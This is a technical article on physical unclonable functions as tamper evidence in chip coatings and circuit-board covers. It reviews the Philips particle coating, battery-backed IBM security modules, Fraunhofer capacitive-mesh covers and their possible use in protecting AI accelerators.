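# Physical unclonable functions in chip coatings and enclosures as tamper evidence

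## What a physical fingerprint is and how it can reveal tampering

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is an object whose random manufacturing variations give a repeatable measurement that is hard to copy or predict. No two etched copper tracks have exactly the same width, and no two transistors have exactly the same strength, so a sensitive enough circuit can tell apart two objects made on the same production line on the same day. The measured values are the object's fingerprint. Maes (2012) points out in *Physically Unclonable Functions* that, like a human fingerprint, it exists from the moment of creation, distinguishes one individual from many of the same kind, and can't be copied to order because nobody controls the process that forms it closely enough.

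The main use of a PUF is to provide a cryptographic key. A device can compute the key from the fingerprint each time it powers up and keep no copy, so its memory holds no key to steal while it is off. If the PUF is an enclosure or coating around a chip, it can also reveal tampering, because anyone who wants to reach the chip must drill, cut or dissolve the material that carries the fingerprint. The damage changes the fingerprint, so the device can no longer compute the key, and this protection needs no battery. Researchers have tried this with particle-filled coatings, covers full of fine electrodes and closed cases that they probe by radio.

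Several proposals since 2025 would apply the idea to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. An accelerator package holds one or more compute dies and several stacks of memory on a common substrate, which a manufacturer solders or sockets to a circuit board. Someone may open a package to get the model weights in its memory or a secret key that proves the chip's identity. The owner may also have a motive to open it if the chip contains a circuit that limits or reports how it is used.

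### Why a fingerprint in the silicon misses an opened package

Most PUFs are part of an integrated circuit. A common kind uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory found on almost every processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters that has two stable states. When the cell powers on, it settles into one of these states, usually depending on a tiny difference in strength between the inverters. In most cells this difference is large enough to produce the same state every time, but in a few it is so small that electrical noise determines the state.

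The start-up pattern of a few thousand SRAM cells is a fingerprint with some noise in it. Maes cites a test of 8,190 bytes of SRAM on several programmable chips. Patterns from different memory blocks differed in 49.97% of their bits, about as much as random patterns would. Repeated readings of one block differed in 3.57% of their bits, and in at most 12% when the temperature changed widely.

An SRAM fingerprint identifies the chip but does not show whether the package around it has been opened. Suppose someone switches a server off, lifts the lid from the processor package and attaches fine wires to the lines that run to memory. The SRAM transistors are unchanged, so when the power returns the cells produce the same pattern, the device derives the same key, and it starts normally with the wires in place. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and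 colleagues, 2019) argues that silicon PUFs in general cannot show, after power-up, whether an attack took place elsewhere in the system while it was off. They also do not protect a data bus on the same chip from probing needles, or the power regulators and external memory chips beside it.

The definition of a PUF does not require tamper evidence. Maes compared eleven kinds of PUF against a list of desirable properties and found that only two distinguish PUFs from other devices: repeated measurements identify the individual object, and nobody can manufacture a physical duplicate. By 2012, experiments had demonstrated tamper evidence only for an optical token read with a laser and for a chip coating. Nobody had published a result either way for the silicon types.

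### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper evidence means that an intrusion leaves a change that a later check can find. A paper seal over a screw provides it, if someone checks the seal. For a PUF, Maes says that any physical alteration should change the measured values more than ordinary noise does, and ideally as much as swapping in a different object would. Tamper resistance is how difficult it is to get in, which hard resin and strong adhesives increase. Tamper response is an action, such as erasing keys, that a device takes when it detects an intrusion.

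In a PUF enclosure, tamper evidence can work almost like a tamper response. If the fingerprint has changed, the device derives the wrong key and its stored data stays encrypted, even if no circuit was powered when the enclosure was drilled. This protects only a device that was off during the attack. In a running device, the key and decrypted data are in ordinary working memory, and a hole in the cover does not erase them. Immler and colleagues therefore use the same sensors to derive the key at power-up and then to monitor the enclosure continuously, with an alarm that triggers erasure. They criticize earlier coating and optical designs for not taking the running device into account.

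### The battery-backed enclosure

For decades, manufacturers protected security hardware with enclosures that a battery-powered circuit monitored continuously, according to the survey *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018). This hardware is typically a hardware security module, a separate computer that holds cryptographic keys for a bank or a data center. IBM still sells such modules and lists its latest, the 4770 card, for its z16 and z17 mainframes.

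In the IBM 4765, an older module described by Immler and colleagues, a flexible polymer envelope covered in opaque resin wraps the whole circuit board. The envelope contains a printed conductive mesh of serpentine tracks on four layers, with tracks at most 300 micrometers apart on the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance, and a drill that breaks a track triggers zeroization, the erasure of every secret in the module. The module can erase its secrets at once because it stores them in battery-powered volatile memory.

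HP's Atalla module has a cruder design. Two covers press on the circuit board, and prying them apart releases the pressure and opens electrical contacts. The mesh in the covers is a single loop with tracks one millimeter wide. Versions of this module nonetheless met levels 3 and 4 (the highest) of FIPS 140-2, the United States government's standard for cryptographic hardware. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erased its secrets when the temperature left a set range.

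The monitoring circuit in this design needs constant power, so once the factory arms it, the battery must last through shipping, storage and service. IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual for its 4769 card that removing battery power destroys the device key and leaves the card permanently inoperable. A technician must power the card through a USB cable while replacing its two coin cells. According to the manual, accidents as well as attacks can trigger the tamper sensors, and the card cannot recover in either case.

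Temperature is the likeliest accident. IBM's data sheet for the 4770, updated in June 2023, sets these limits from the day of manufacture:

| Condition | Permitted temperature |
|---|---|
| Shipping, in the original insulated box with gel packs | −34 °C to +60 °C |
| Storage | +1 °C to +60 °C |
| Operation | +5 °C to +40 °C |

Outside these limits, the sensors can permanently disable the card. Its operating temperature range is slightly wider than the 4765's +10 °C to +35 °C, but the card draws at most about 23 watts, a small fraction of what an AI accelerator draws. Immler and colleagues add that peak temperatures and vibration in transit often exceed those in service, so false alarms are most likely before the customer receives the module. They also object to the specialized production of the envelopes, which ties a buyer to a single supplier.

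A PUF enclosure removes the battery and most of this burden, but nothing monitors the cover while the device is switched off. An attacker can work on the device for months in that state and only has to make sure that the fingerprint comes out right at the next power-up. Immler and colleagues acknowledge that they must therefore consider a wider range of attacks.

### From measurement to key

Enrollment is the first trusted measurement of the fingerprint, normally done at the factory. The device measures each sensor and quantizes the result, sorting the analog value into one of a fixed number of intervals. The interval numbers together give the key. The device then computes helper data, non-secret information that lets a later, noisy measurement yield the same key, and stores it in ordinary memory. It encrypts whatever it has to protect and discards the key. Reconstruction happens in the field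 at each power-up, when the device measures again, applies the helper data and an error-correcting code, and either recovers the key or fails.

A simplified example has four sensors, A to D, each giving a reading between 0 and 80. Eight intervals of width 10, numbered 0 to 7, cover this range, and the interval number gives three bits per sensor. One of the two parts of the helper data is an offset for each sensor, the amount that would move its enrolled reading to the middle of its interval. The device adds this offset to every later reading so that small variations don't push the reading into a neighboring interval.

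| Sensor | Enrolled reading | Interval and bits | Public offset | Noisy reading | Interval after offset | Reading after drilling | Interval after offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 2 (010) | +2 | 24 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| B | 47 | 4 (100) | −2 | 46 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 68 | 6 (110) | −3 | 74 | 7 | 74 | 7 |
| D | 31 | 3 (011) | +4 | 29 | 3 | 29 | 3 |

Sensor D's reading has fallen from 31 to 29, crossing the interval border at 30, but the offset of +4 brings it to 33, which is in the correct interval. Sensor C has drifted too far for its offset to correct, so its reading is in interval 7 instead of 6.

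The second part of the helper data is a remainder that the device uses to correct C. At enrollment the device multiplied the four interval numbers by 1, 2, 3 and 4, added the results and kept the remainder after division by 9. The sum was 2 + 8 + 18 + 12 = 40, which leaves 4. The noisy reading gives 2 + 8 + 21 + 12 = 43, which leaves 7. An error of one interval changes the remainder by 1 in A, 2 in B, 3 in C and 4 in D, upward or downward, and all eight changes are distinct. A remainder that is 3 too high therefore means that C is one interval too high. The device lowers C from 7 to 6 and recovers the original twelve bits.

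Suppose someone drills through sensor B while the device is off, and its reading drops to 8. The intervals are now 2, 0, 7 and 3, which give a sum of 35 and a remainder of 8. The remainder is 4 too high, so the device follows the rule and changes sensor D from 3 to 2, although B is the damaged sensor. The resulting intervals, 2, 0, 7 and 2, produce the wrong key, and the stored data fails to decrypt.

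Helper data reveals some information about the secret. Twelve bits allow 4,096 combinations, but anyone who reads the public remainder can narrow these to about 455. Designers must therefore use more sensor values than the key length alone would require.

Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, compare the two usual ways of choosing intervals. Intervals of equal width, as in the toy example, give every value the same risk of error. But real readings cluster around an average, so the middle intervals come up more often. This lowers the min-entropy, which measures, in bits, how hard a value is to guess for an attacker who tries the likeliest value first. Intervals of equal probability remove that advantage, but they are narrow in the middle, where noise causes more errors, and wide at the edges, where damage can go unnoticed. With these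 intervals, the usual offsets also reveal something about the secret.

### Tolerating noise but not holes

The toy device can miss the tampering if the drill only clips sensor B. If B's reading falls from 47 to 36, the offset takes it to 34, in interval 3, and with the other three sensors unchanged the remainder is 2. That is 2 too low, so the device raises B by one interval, recovers the right key and starts up despite the hole in its cover. This happens because the error correction cannot distinguish slight damage from a shift caused by cold weather.

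Noise, heat, humidity and aging all change the measured values. Every design must tolerate these changes, because a legitimate owner loses the protected data if the device can't reproduce the key. Maringer and Hiller give the usual target as a probability above 1 − 10⁻⁶, or even 1 − 10⁻⁹, of recovering the correct key. Wider quantization intervals or a stronger error-correcting code help meet this target, but they also let a larger hole go undetected. Compensating for temperature eases this conflict because its effect is largely predictable, but random measurement noise remains.

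The smallest hole an enclosure must detect depends on what an attacker can do through it. Immler and colleagues chose a diameter of 300 micrometers, in line with the test rules for payment hardware and the commercial enclosures they examined. The tip of a probing needle is much thinner, but it is very short, and the shaft behind it can be 500 micrometers thick.

An attacker may also be able to do the reconstruction without the device. In the toy example, someone who has destroyed sensor B but manages to measure A, C and D can put those three values into the public sum and work out from the remainder that B must have been 4.

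## Coatings with random particles: the Philips chip of 2006

Philips Research in the Netherlands developed the chip coating that Maes counted among the few PUFs with demonstrated tamper evidence. *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues, 2006) described a chip that measures its own coating from below and computes a key from the result. The design was intended for smart cards, SIM cards and similar security chips. These chips kept their keys in memory, and an attacker could read the keys after removing the layers above it.

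Chip makers already used coatings that were hard to remove, and some added sensors that gave a yes-or-no signal for whether the coating was still there. An attacker can interfere with that signal using a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires chips with a fine stream of ions. The Philips chip computes its key from the measured values themselves, so forging a "yes" doesn't help the attacker. Tuyls and colleagues started from an "active coating" that Reinhard Posch had proposed in 1998.

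### The coating and its sensors

The coating is aluminophosphate, a hard and chemically fairly inert material, mixed with particles of titanium dioxide and titanium nitride. The titanium nitride absorbs light from infrared to ultraviolet, so nobody can see the circuits through the layer. The manufacturer sprays the mixture onto the finished chip, and the particles settle in random places. They vary in size and shape, and their dielectric constant (a measure of how much a material raises the capacitance of electrodes near it) differs from that of the aluminophosphate, so the coating's capacitance varies from spot to spot.

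The chip's top metal layer, under the coating, contains 31 sensors. Each is a pair of aluminum combs with interlocking teeth, 120 micrometers on a side. The electric field between the teeth reaches up into the coating, so the particles directly above a sensor affect its capacitance, which averages about 0.18 picofarads. The readings are random enough only if the particles are not much larger than the gaps between the teeth. An attacker who puts electrodes on top of the coating measures different values, because the capacitance depends on exactly where the particles are relative to the electrodes.

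### Measuring capacitance by counting

To read a sensor, the chip connects it to an oscillator whose period depends on the sensor's capacitance. A counter records how many clock cycles pass during 1,024 oscillations, so a larger capacitance gives a higher count. The count also depends on the oscillator's own circuitry, the temperature and the supply voltage. To remove these influences, the chip takes one count with no sensor connected and another with a fixed reference sensor. It subtracts the count with no sensor from the other two, then divides the sensor's result by the reference's. One of the 31 sensors serves as the reference, which leaves 30 for the fingerprint.

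Suppose the counts are 5,000 with no sensor, 7,000 with the reference and 7,400 with sensor A. The coating over A contributes 2,400, the coating over the reference contributes 2,000, and the ratio is 1.2. If the chip warms up, the count with no sensor might rise to 5,100 and both contributions might rise by 5%, to 2,520 and 2,100. The raw count for A would then be 7,620, but the ratio would still be 1.2. The method relies on temperature changing all the sensors in the same proportion, which Tuyls and colleagues assume in their model.

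In the experiment they also subtracted the average of all the sensors on the same chip. The spraying process leaves a thicker coating on some chips than on others, which would otherwise shift all of a chip's values in the same direction.

### From thirty readings to 90 bits

Tuyls and colleagues measured 36 chips. Repeated readings of the same sensor had a standard deviation of 0.97 counter units, and readings of different sensors had a standard deviation of 18.8. The variation between sensors, which carries the information, was therefore about 19 times the noise.

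They estimated the distribution of readings from all 1,080 sensors and divided it into eight intervals of equal probability, which gives three bits per sensor. The chip first converts a reading into the fraction of all readings that are lower, so a reading higher than 40% of them becomes 0.40. Multiplying by eight gives 3.2, which is in interval 3, between 3 and 4. The public offset is +0.3, which moves the value to the middle of the interval, 3.5.

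Converting to ranks first prevents the leak that equal-probability intervals cause with the usual offsets. After the conversion, every offset between −0.5 and +0.5 is equally likely in every interval, so an offset of +0.3 doesn't help an attacker tell whether the reading belongs in interval 3 or interval 6. This holds as long as attackers don't know the distribution better than the manufacturer does.

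The chip then writes the interval numbers in a Gray code, an ordering of bit patterns in which neighbors differ in a single bit. For eight intervals, numbered 0 to 7, the order can be 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. If noise pushes a reading from interval 3 into interval 4, the pattern changes from 010 to 110, and only one bit is wrong. In ordinary binary, the same error would change 011 to 100, and all three bits would be wrong.

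Thirty sensors give a fingerprint of 90 bits. Fingerprints of different chips differed in half of their bits on average, as random strings would. Fingerprints from the same chip differed in fewer than 4 bits.

In this design the fingerprint hides a separate key. At enrollment the chip chooses this key at random and uses an error-correcting code to expand it to the length of the fingerprint. The chip then combines the expanded key with the fingerprint by XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and stores the result as helper data. In the field it combines the helper data with a new measurement of the fingerprint in the same way. This returns the expanded key with a few wrong bits, which the code corrects.

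An ideal code that corrects 4 errors in 90 bits would leave a key of about 66 bits. A BCH code, which is a standard practical code, turns 63 of the bits into a 45-bit key, and a second code could use the other 27. Both keys are much shorter than the 128 bits that Tuyls and colleagues would want in practice. They calculate that a 128-bit key needs a 174-bit fingerprint, which would take 58 sensors with a combined area of less than one square millimeter.

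A sample of 36 chips is too small to show that reconstruction fails less than once in a million attempts, the usual target for later designs. Tuyls and colleagues also report no aging tests.

### Why the theory promised more bits

Skoric, Maubach, Tuyls and colleagues (2006), in *Information-theoretic analysis of coating PUFs*, calculated how much randomness one sensor could provide, simplifying the sensor to two parallel plates with the coating between them. They found that the entropy of its capacitance, the average information in a noise-free measurement, grows in proportion to √n × (log n)^(3/2), where n is the number of particles in a straight row from one plate to the other. Smaller particles give a larger n and more possible arrangements. Tuyls and colleagues used the formula to derive 6.6 bits per sensor for the Philips coating.

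Skoric and colleagues found that in noisy conditions the number of extractable bits falls as n increases. The effects of many small particles average out, so the capacitances of different sensors move closer together and the same amount of noise hides more of the differences. Skoric and colleagues derived the best particle count from the noise level, the sensor geometry and the dielectric constants. Roy, Klootwijk and colleagues (2009), in *Comb Capacitor Structures for On-Chip Physical Uncloneable Function*, later adjusted the mixture in the laboratory until the capacitances of their comb sensors varied as widely as possible.

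The noise measured on the Philips chips rules out 6.6 bits per sensor. If the noise and the variation between sensors both follow a bell curve, their standard deviations of 0.97 and 18.8 allow at most about 4.3 bits per sensor, even with ideal encoding. The chip yields less than that. Tuyls and colleagues found that with more than 8.8 intervals, over 10% of readings would land in the wrong one, so they used eight, which gives three bits. Even an ideal error-correcting code uses about a quarter of those, leaving 2.2 bits per sensor.

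The 10% figure is higher than the average noise would produce. Even the narrowest of the eight intervals is about six units wide, six times the standard deviation of the noise, so normally distributed noise would almost never push a value from the middle of an interval across a border. Some sensors, or some temperatures, were probably much noisier than average.

### Holes made with an ion beam

Tuyls and colleagues then damaged coated chips on purpose, with beams of gallium or argon ions. The coating was 6 micrometers thick, and none of the holes went all the way through it. They measured how much the reading of the sensor under each hole changed:

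| Beam | Area of the hole | Depth | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 100 × 100 µm | 1.5 µm | −40 |
| Gallium | 15 × 15 µm | 4 µm | −34 |
| Argon | 100 × 100 µm | 1.5 µm | −28 |

All three changes are at least 28 times the normal noise. On a chip with two of the large gallium holes, 14 of the 90 fingerprint bits changed. The error-correcting code can correct only 4, so the chip can't recover its key. Across the experiments, between 8 and 14 bits changed.

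These numbers depend on the damage spreading beyond the hole. Each sensor contributes only three bits, so a hole that affected only the sensor beneath it would change at most three bits, which the code could correct. Several sensors changed in the test because gallium ions had lodged in the coating and altered its electrical behavior at a distance. A tool that left less material in the coating might change fewer bits of the fingerprint. The narrowest hole in the published results was 15 micrometers wide, and Tuyls and colleagues don't give a separate bit count for it.

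### An attacker who reads the damaged fingerprint

A wrong key stops the chip from working, but it can still help an attacker. Tuyls and colleagues consider someone who makes a hole, lets the chip start up and uses a microprobe to capture the damaged fingerprint as the chip computes with it. This attacker gets only one chance, because the chip shuts down permanently if the reconstructed key doesn't match the public key stored at enrollment. The manufacturer signs that public key and the helper data, and the chip checks both signatures during each reconstruction.

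The attacker now has the damaged fingerprint and the helper data, which the chip stores in ordinary readable memory. With these, the attacker can work offline through the possible original fingerprints that are close to the damaged one. Tuyls and colleagues estimate the number of candidate keys as

2^(n × (h(χ) − h(Rα)))

where n is the length of the fingerprint in bits, χ is the fraction of bits in which the damaged fingerprint differs from the enrolled one, and Rα is the error rate that the code can correct. The function h gives the number of bits per position that it takes to describe which positions are wrong. The first term counts the ways in which the fingerprint could have changed, and the second subtracts what the helper data reveals.

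For a 128-bit key, n is 174. Noise flips 1 bit in 30, and the damage flips 11 in 90, the middle of the observed range. Together they give a χ of 0.147, slightly less than their sum because a bit that flips twice is right again. Rα is 4 in 90, or 0.044. h(χ) is then 0.603 and h(Rα) is 0.262. Their difference multiplied by 174 is about 59, so the formula gives about 2⁵⁹ candidate keys. Tuyls and colleagues print 2⁵¹, which does not follow from the inputs they list.

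The corrected figure is several hundred times higher, but it is still low for a 128-bit key. Tuyls and colleagues conclude that an invasive attack reveals only a small amount of information about the key, yet by their own formula the attacker learns more than half of it. In 1998 a purpose-built machine searched the 2⁵⁶ keys of an older cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, in a few days. Each guess here also takes a slower public-key calculation, but a search of this size is now within reach of a well-funded attacker.

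The result is also very sensitive to the amount of damage. At 8 changed bits in 90 the formula gives about 2⁴⁵ candidates, and at 14 it gives about 2⁷². Tuyls and colleagues assume that the same fraction of bits would change on a chip with 174 bits as on their test chip with 90. But a hole of a given size damages the same number of sensors however many the chip has. If the same attack changed 11 bits in 174, the formula would leave only about 2³² candidates, which an ordinary computer could search. This problem grows with the size of the coated area, because adding sensors lengthens the key without increasing the damage from a single hole.

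The attacker also has the advantage of knowing which sensors are under the hole, but the formula treats the damage as if it could be anywhere in the fingerprint.

### Limits of the coated chip

Tuyls and colleagues name two open problems. The first is side channels, meaning information that leaks through a circuit's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Designers know how to protect the cryptographic part of the chip, but the measuring circuit handles the raw fingerprint, and an attacker who could follow its oscillations from outside might learn the counts without touching the coating. In 2006 the researchers were still investigating this and considering countermeasures, but had heard of no leak.

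The other problem is that the coating covers only the side of the chip with the metal layers, so an attacker can thin the silicon from behind and reach the transistors while the coating stays intact. Tuyls and colleagues left open whether the technique could also protect the back. This matters even more for AI accelerators, whose dies usually sit face down with their backs toward the cooler.

The design also depends on memory that an attacker can read but not change, which the Philips researchers did not build. This memory holds the public key for checking signatures. If an attacker with an ion beam could replace the key, the chip would accept forged helper data. The permanent shutdown must also work reliably, because an attacker who disabled it could try again with the same chip.

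### Patents and later coatings

The patent application *Attack Detection with Coating PUF* (2008) has a priority date of April 11, 2006, in the same year as the paper. In its method, the device re-measures a token it contains, such as a coating, corrects the noise with helper data and compares the result with the enrollment data. A match means that the token is genuine and undamaged. An ion beam might forge the yes-or-no result of this on-chip comparison, so the method is safer if the device also needs the fingerprint for its key. The application appeared in Europe, China, Japan and the United States between 2007 and 2009, but the European Patent Office's record lists no granted patent in any of them.

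Another application, *On-Chip Estimation of Key-Extraction Parameters for Physical Tokens* (2008), covers a chip that has the same kind of particle coating and estimates the key-extraction parameters itself. *On the Amount of Entropy in PUFs* (Tuyls and Skoric, 2007) puts coatings and optical tokens into a common theoretical framework.

The chip maker Maxim Integrated obtained a patent on a related design in November 2016. In *Device and method with physical unclonable function* (2016), Parvarandeh describes a glass coating with glass beads over an array of electrodes on the chip. The beads are about one micrometer across, and in one example the coating is three micrometers thick. A controller measures the capacitance between electrodes and can erase the chip's data if the values have changed. Parvarandeh writes that such a coating is difficult to make cheaply and to keep stable against moisture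 and temperature over time. The researchers and inventors who took up the idea after 2006 name no product that uses it.

Researchers still criticized the small variation in capacitance. Biba, Boche and colleagues (2022), in *Fabrication and Characterization of 2-Bit per Capacitor as Functional Structures*, explain that the particles in earlier coatings act mostly like capacitors in series with the rest of the layer, so they contribute little to the total capacitance. Because the variation is so small, slight heating of the measuring equipment can be enough to change the bits.

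Their alternative uses particles only as a mold. They mix aluminum particles into liquid glass, spread the mixture on a wafer, harden it, and dissolve the particles with acid. This leaves random holes in a glass layer 200 nanometers thick. A metal electrode on top extends into the holes, where 5 to 10 nanometers of insulation separate it from the silicon below. The capacitance depends strongly on the area of the holes. Measured values ranged from 3 to 36 picofarads with silicon dioxide as the insulation and from 2 to 98 picofarads with titanium dioxide.

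Biba and colleagues made 49 chips on each of three wafers, with 195 capacitors per chip, and took two bits from each capacitor. They present two bits per capacitor as a first, although Tuyls and colleagues had taken three from each sensor in 2006. Biba and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.21%, much lower than on the Philips chips, but the comparison favors their design because they measured at 25 °C with a precise laboratory instrument and had no readout circuit on the chip. They left temperature, aging and on-chip measurement for later work. They aimed to identify genuine chips in car makers' supply chains and did not test whether damage to the layer changes the fingerprint.

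Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues (*Glitter PUF*, 2025) apply random particles to a whole circuit board. They place a small wide-angle camera in the middle of the board with five LEDs around it, pour clear resin mixed with glitter over everything and close it in a light-tight box. The camera photographs the reflections from inside the resin, and the device computes a key from the most stable parts of the image. Because light bounces between the glitter particles, a hole outside the camera's view should also change the image.

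The prototype went through 23 temperature cycles between −10 °C and 60 °C. The image changed at first and then settled, so Moeskops and colleagues recommend taking the enrollment image only after such cycling. They then drilled into the resin with bits from 0.1 to 3 millimeters in diameter. After each hole, fewer than a quarter of the image segments were correct, and the device needs all of them to be correct to produce its key.

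Moeskops and colleagues conclude that the device can detect a hole of 0.1 millimeters, but the evidence for this smallest size is weak. A picture taken before any drilling matched the reference about as badly as the picture taken after the 0.1-millimeter hole, so the mismatch may have had another cause. With one of their settings, the share of correct segments dropped sharply only at about 1 millimeter. Most settings needed exposures of 40 to 55 seconds for the best picture, and the device averages 20 pictures for each reading. They call exposures this long impractical for a product and suggest brighter LEDs or smaller, more transparent glitter.

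## Covers with a capacitive mesh: the Fraunhofer prototypes

A particle coating protects one chip but leaves the circuit board around it exposed. Immler and colleagues object that every chip on the board would need its own custom coating, and that an attacker could still disturb the supply voltage or record the power consumption. They instead enclose the whole board in a thin plastic sheet full of fine metal tracks, which contains the fingerprint.

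Three institutes of Fraunhofer, a German organization for applied research, cooperate on this work. According to Fraunhofer's *Protective sheath for embedded systems*, EMFT contributes the foil, AISEC the security design and IMS the microelectronics. The in-house program COPYCAT also produced a tamper-evident foil with a built-in PUF, according to Fraunhofer IMS's *Protection of trustworthy hardware*.

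At the Embedded World trade fair, AISEC showed an early version, a self-adhesive film with metal electrodes that a board's own controller could read (eeNews Europe, *Stick a PUF to your hardware*). The researchers were still trying out electrode patterns and correction methods, because the film could shrink or expand with temperature. They thought it might reach the market within two to three years.

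*B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) describes an envelope that encloses the entire device. A unit inside first checks the mesh for broken and shorted tracks and only then derives a key from the mesh's capacitances. The key decrypts and authenticates the device's firmware. Hiller (2018), in *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber-Physical Systems*, called the technology a first step toward battery-free tamper protection for high-security equipment and said the next step was to turn the prototype into a product.

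The envelope required a customized manufacturing process. For the 2019 cover, AISEC worked with DSO National Laboratories in Singapore to find out how well ordinary commercial parts would work. They used flexible printed circuit boards, which are thin plastic sheets with etched copper tracks that many companies make. One cover goes on top of the protected circuit board and another underneath. At a conference in Atlanta in August 2019, Immler and colleagues said that envelopes are harder to make but give the best geometric protection, while covers are simpler and less secure. They published far more measurements on this cover than on the envelope, including statistics for 115 pieces and a series of drilling attacks.

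### Five conductive layers

The top cover measures 140 by 140 millimeters and is about a quarter of a millimeter thick. From the outside in, it consists of:

| Layer | Thickness (µm) |
|---|---|
| **Outer shield** | 27 |
| Bonding and insulation | 52.5 |
| **Transmitting electrodes** | 24 |
| Polyimide film | 12 |
| **Receiving electrodes** | 24 |
| Bonding and insulation | 52.5 |
| **Inner shield** | 12 |
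| Polyimide film | 12 |
| **Connectors and wiring** | 27 |
| Total | 243 |

The five conductive layers are in bold. The two electrode layers form the sensor. A signal on a transmitting electrode drives a small current into each receiving electrode that crosses it, and the size of the current depends on the capacitance between the two.

The grounded shields protect the sensor from outside interference and make it harder to approach. The capacitance between an electrode and the shields is about 1.8 nanofarads, 36 times the 50 picofarads between a transmitting and a receiving electrode. Removing part of the shield or disconnecting it from ground therefore disrupts the measurement so much that it stops working.

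Older battery-backed enclosures mostly measure the resistance of their tracks. Immler and colleagues consider this unsuitable for a device that can be switched off, because an attacker then has time to measure a track and replace it with a matching resistor. Capacitances of a few femtofarads (10⁻¹⁵ F) are much harder to imitate. They also depend on nearby layers and objects, whereas a resistance measurement detects only changes in the track itself.

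The mesh has 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes. Each crosses all 16 electrodes of the other layer, which makes 256 sensor nodes. The tracks are 100 micrometers wide and 100 micrometers apart, and each electrode winds back and forth so that it crosses each electrode of the other layer about 1,800 times. Each crossing is a capacitor of about 27 femtofarads, and the 1,800 crossings together give a node its 50 picofarads. A crossing and its share of the gaps occupy 0.2 by 0.2 millimeters, so each node covers about 72 square millimeters.

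The track width determines the smallest drill that the mesh is sure to detect. With equal tracks and gaps, a drill must be at least three track widths across to cut completely through a track wherever it lands, which is 300 micrometers for this cover. Some manufacturers can make tracks as narrow as 25 micrometers, but over an area this large, narrow tracks are more likely to have breaks or shorts. Immler and colleagues chose 100 micrometers to limit the number of defective covers.

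The fingerprint comes from irregularities that etching leaves in the width and surface of the copper. Philips had to add particles to its coating to get enough randomness, but the manufacturer of these covers does nothing extra to create it.

### Why neighbors are measured as differences

Nodes have a nominal capacitance of about 50,000 femtofarads, and manufacturing variation changes the difference between neighboring nodes by only about 30 femtofarads. The circuit can also measure a single node, but the noise of that measurement is about 30 femtofarads, as large as the variation it would have to detect.

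The nominal part is also partly predictable. Copper thickness and track width change gradually across a production panel, so node values tend to be high in one area and low in another. Someone with other covers from the same factory could learn this pattern. Adjacent nodes have almost the same nominal capacitance, so subtracting one value from the other removes most of the pattern and leaves the local randomness.

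The subtraction happens inside the cover. The circuit sends a 33.3 kHz sine wave into one transmitting electrode and the same wave upside down into its neighbor. Both waves drive a current into the same receiving electrode. If the two nodes have capacitances C₁ and C₂, the current is

I = jωV × C₁ − jωV × C₂ = jωV × (C₁ − C₂)

where V is the amplitude of the waves, ω their angular frequency and j the imaginary unit, which marks a quarter-cycle shift between voltage and current. The nominal parts cancel before they reach an amplifier, so the circuit can use its full sensitivity on the remainder, a few nanoamperes at most.

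If two neighbors have capacitances of 50,020 and 49,990 femtofarads, their difference is 30 femtofarads. Warming that raises both by 1% adds about 500 femtofarads to each, but only 0.3 to the difference. The 16 transmitting electrodes form eight fixed pairs, and each pair gives one difference on each of the 16 receiving electrodes, so a cover has 8 × 16 = 128 differential nodes.

This method also avoids the side channel that the Philips researchers left open, because the Fraunhofer circuit measures every node at the same frequency and for the same length of time. The signal on the transmitting electrodes contains no secret, and the signal on the receiving electrodes is very weak.

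### Measurements on 115 covers

Immler and colleagues measured 115 top covers with the same circuit in a temperature-controlled room, averaging at least 100 readings of each cover. The differential node values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29.6 femtofarads. The noise of a single reading was 1.7 femtofarads. Averaging ten readings reduced the noise to about 0.5 femtofarads and took 384 milliseconds for the whole cover, which they accepted as a start-up delay. The variation between nodes was then about 57 times the noise, compared with 19 times on the Philips chips.

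The researchers measured several covers again on a second circuit board and got almost identical values, so the fingerprint comes from the cover and not from the electronics. They also looked for places where the values vary little between covers, because an attacker would prefer to drill there. Two of the 128 nodes varied less than the rest because the cover's irregular shape had pushed their values to the end of the measuring range. The researchers planned to correct the layout.

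A few covers had unusual absolute capacitances. Immler and colleagues attribute these to tiny cracks in the copper at the flaps, which have to bend tightly around the edge of the assembly.

### From variation to bits

The number of bits in a node depends on how widely its values vary and how finely the device can divide them. A node's value is the sum of about 1,800 small random capacitances, so its values follow a bell curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of this curve and Δ the width of the quantization intervals.

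A value falls into an interval near x with a probability of about f(x) × Δ, where f is the height of the bell curve at x. The Shannon entropy H is the average of −log₂ of this probability, which splits into the average of −log₂ f(x) and a constant −log₂ Δ. For a bell curve centered on zero,

−log₂ f(x) = log₂(σ√(2π)) + (x² / 2σ²) × log₂ e

The average of x² is σ², so the last term averages to half of log₂ e. Adding the parts gives

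H = log₂(σ√(2π)) + ½ log₂ e − log₂ Δ = log₂(σ√(2πe) / Δ)

The square root of 2πe is about 4.13. Taking the difference between two independent nodes multiplies the standard deviation by √2 and so adds half a bit, but it also halves the number of nodes.

Immler and colleagues make each interval 2 × 3.29 noise standard deviations wide, because normally distributed noise stays within 3.29 standard deviations of its mean 99.9% of the time. With the usual public offsets, a node then gives a wrong result about once in a thousand readings.

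- With single readings the noise is 1.7 femtofarads and the interval is 11.3 wide. The formula gives log₂(4.13 × 29.6 / 11.3), or about 3.4 bits per differential node.
- With ten readings the interval shrinks to 3.4 femtofarads, and the result is log₂(4.13 × 29.6 / 3.4), or about 5.2 bits.

A cover has 128 differential nodes with 5.2 bits each, or about 665 bits in total. At the design stage, the researchers had calculated 704 bits based on a smaller variation and intervals only one femtofarad wide.

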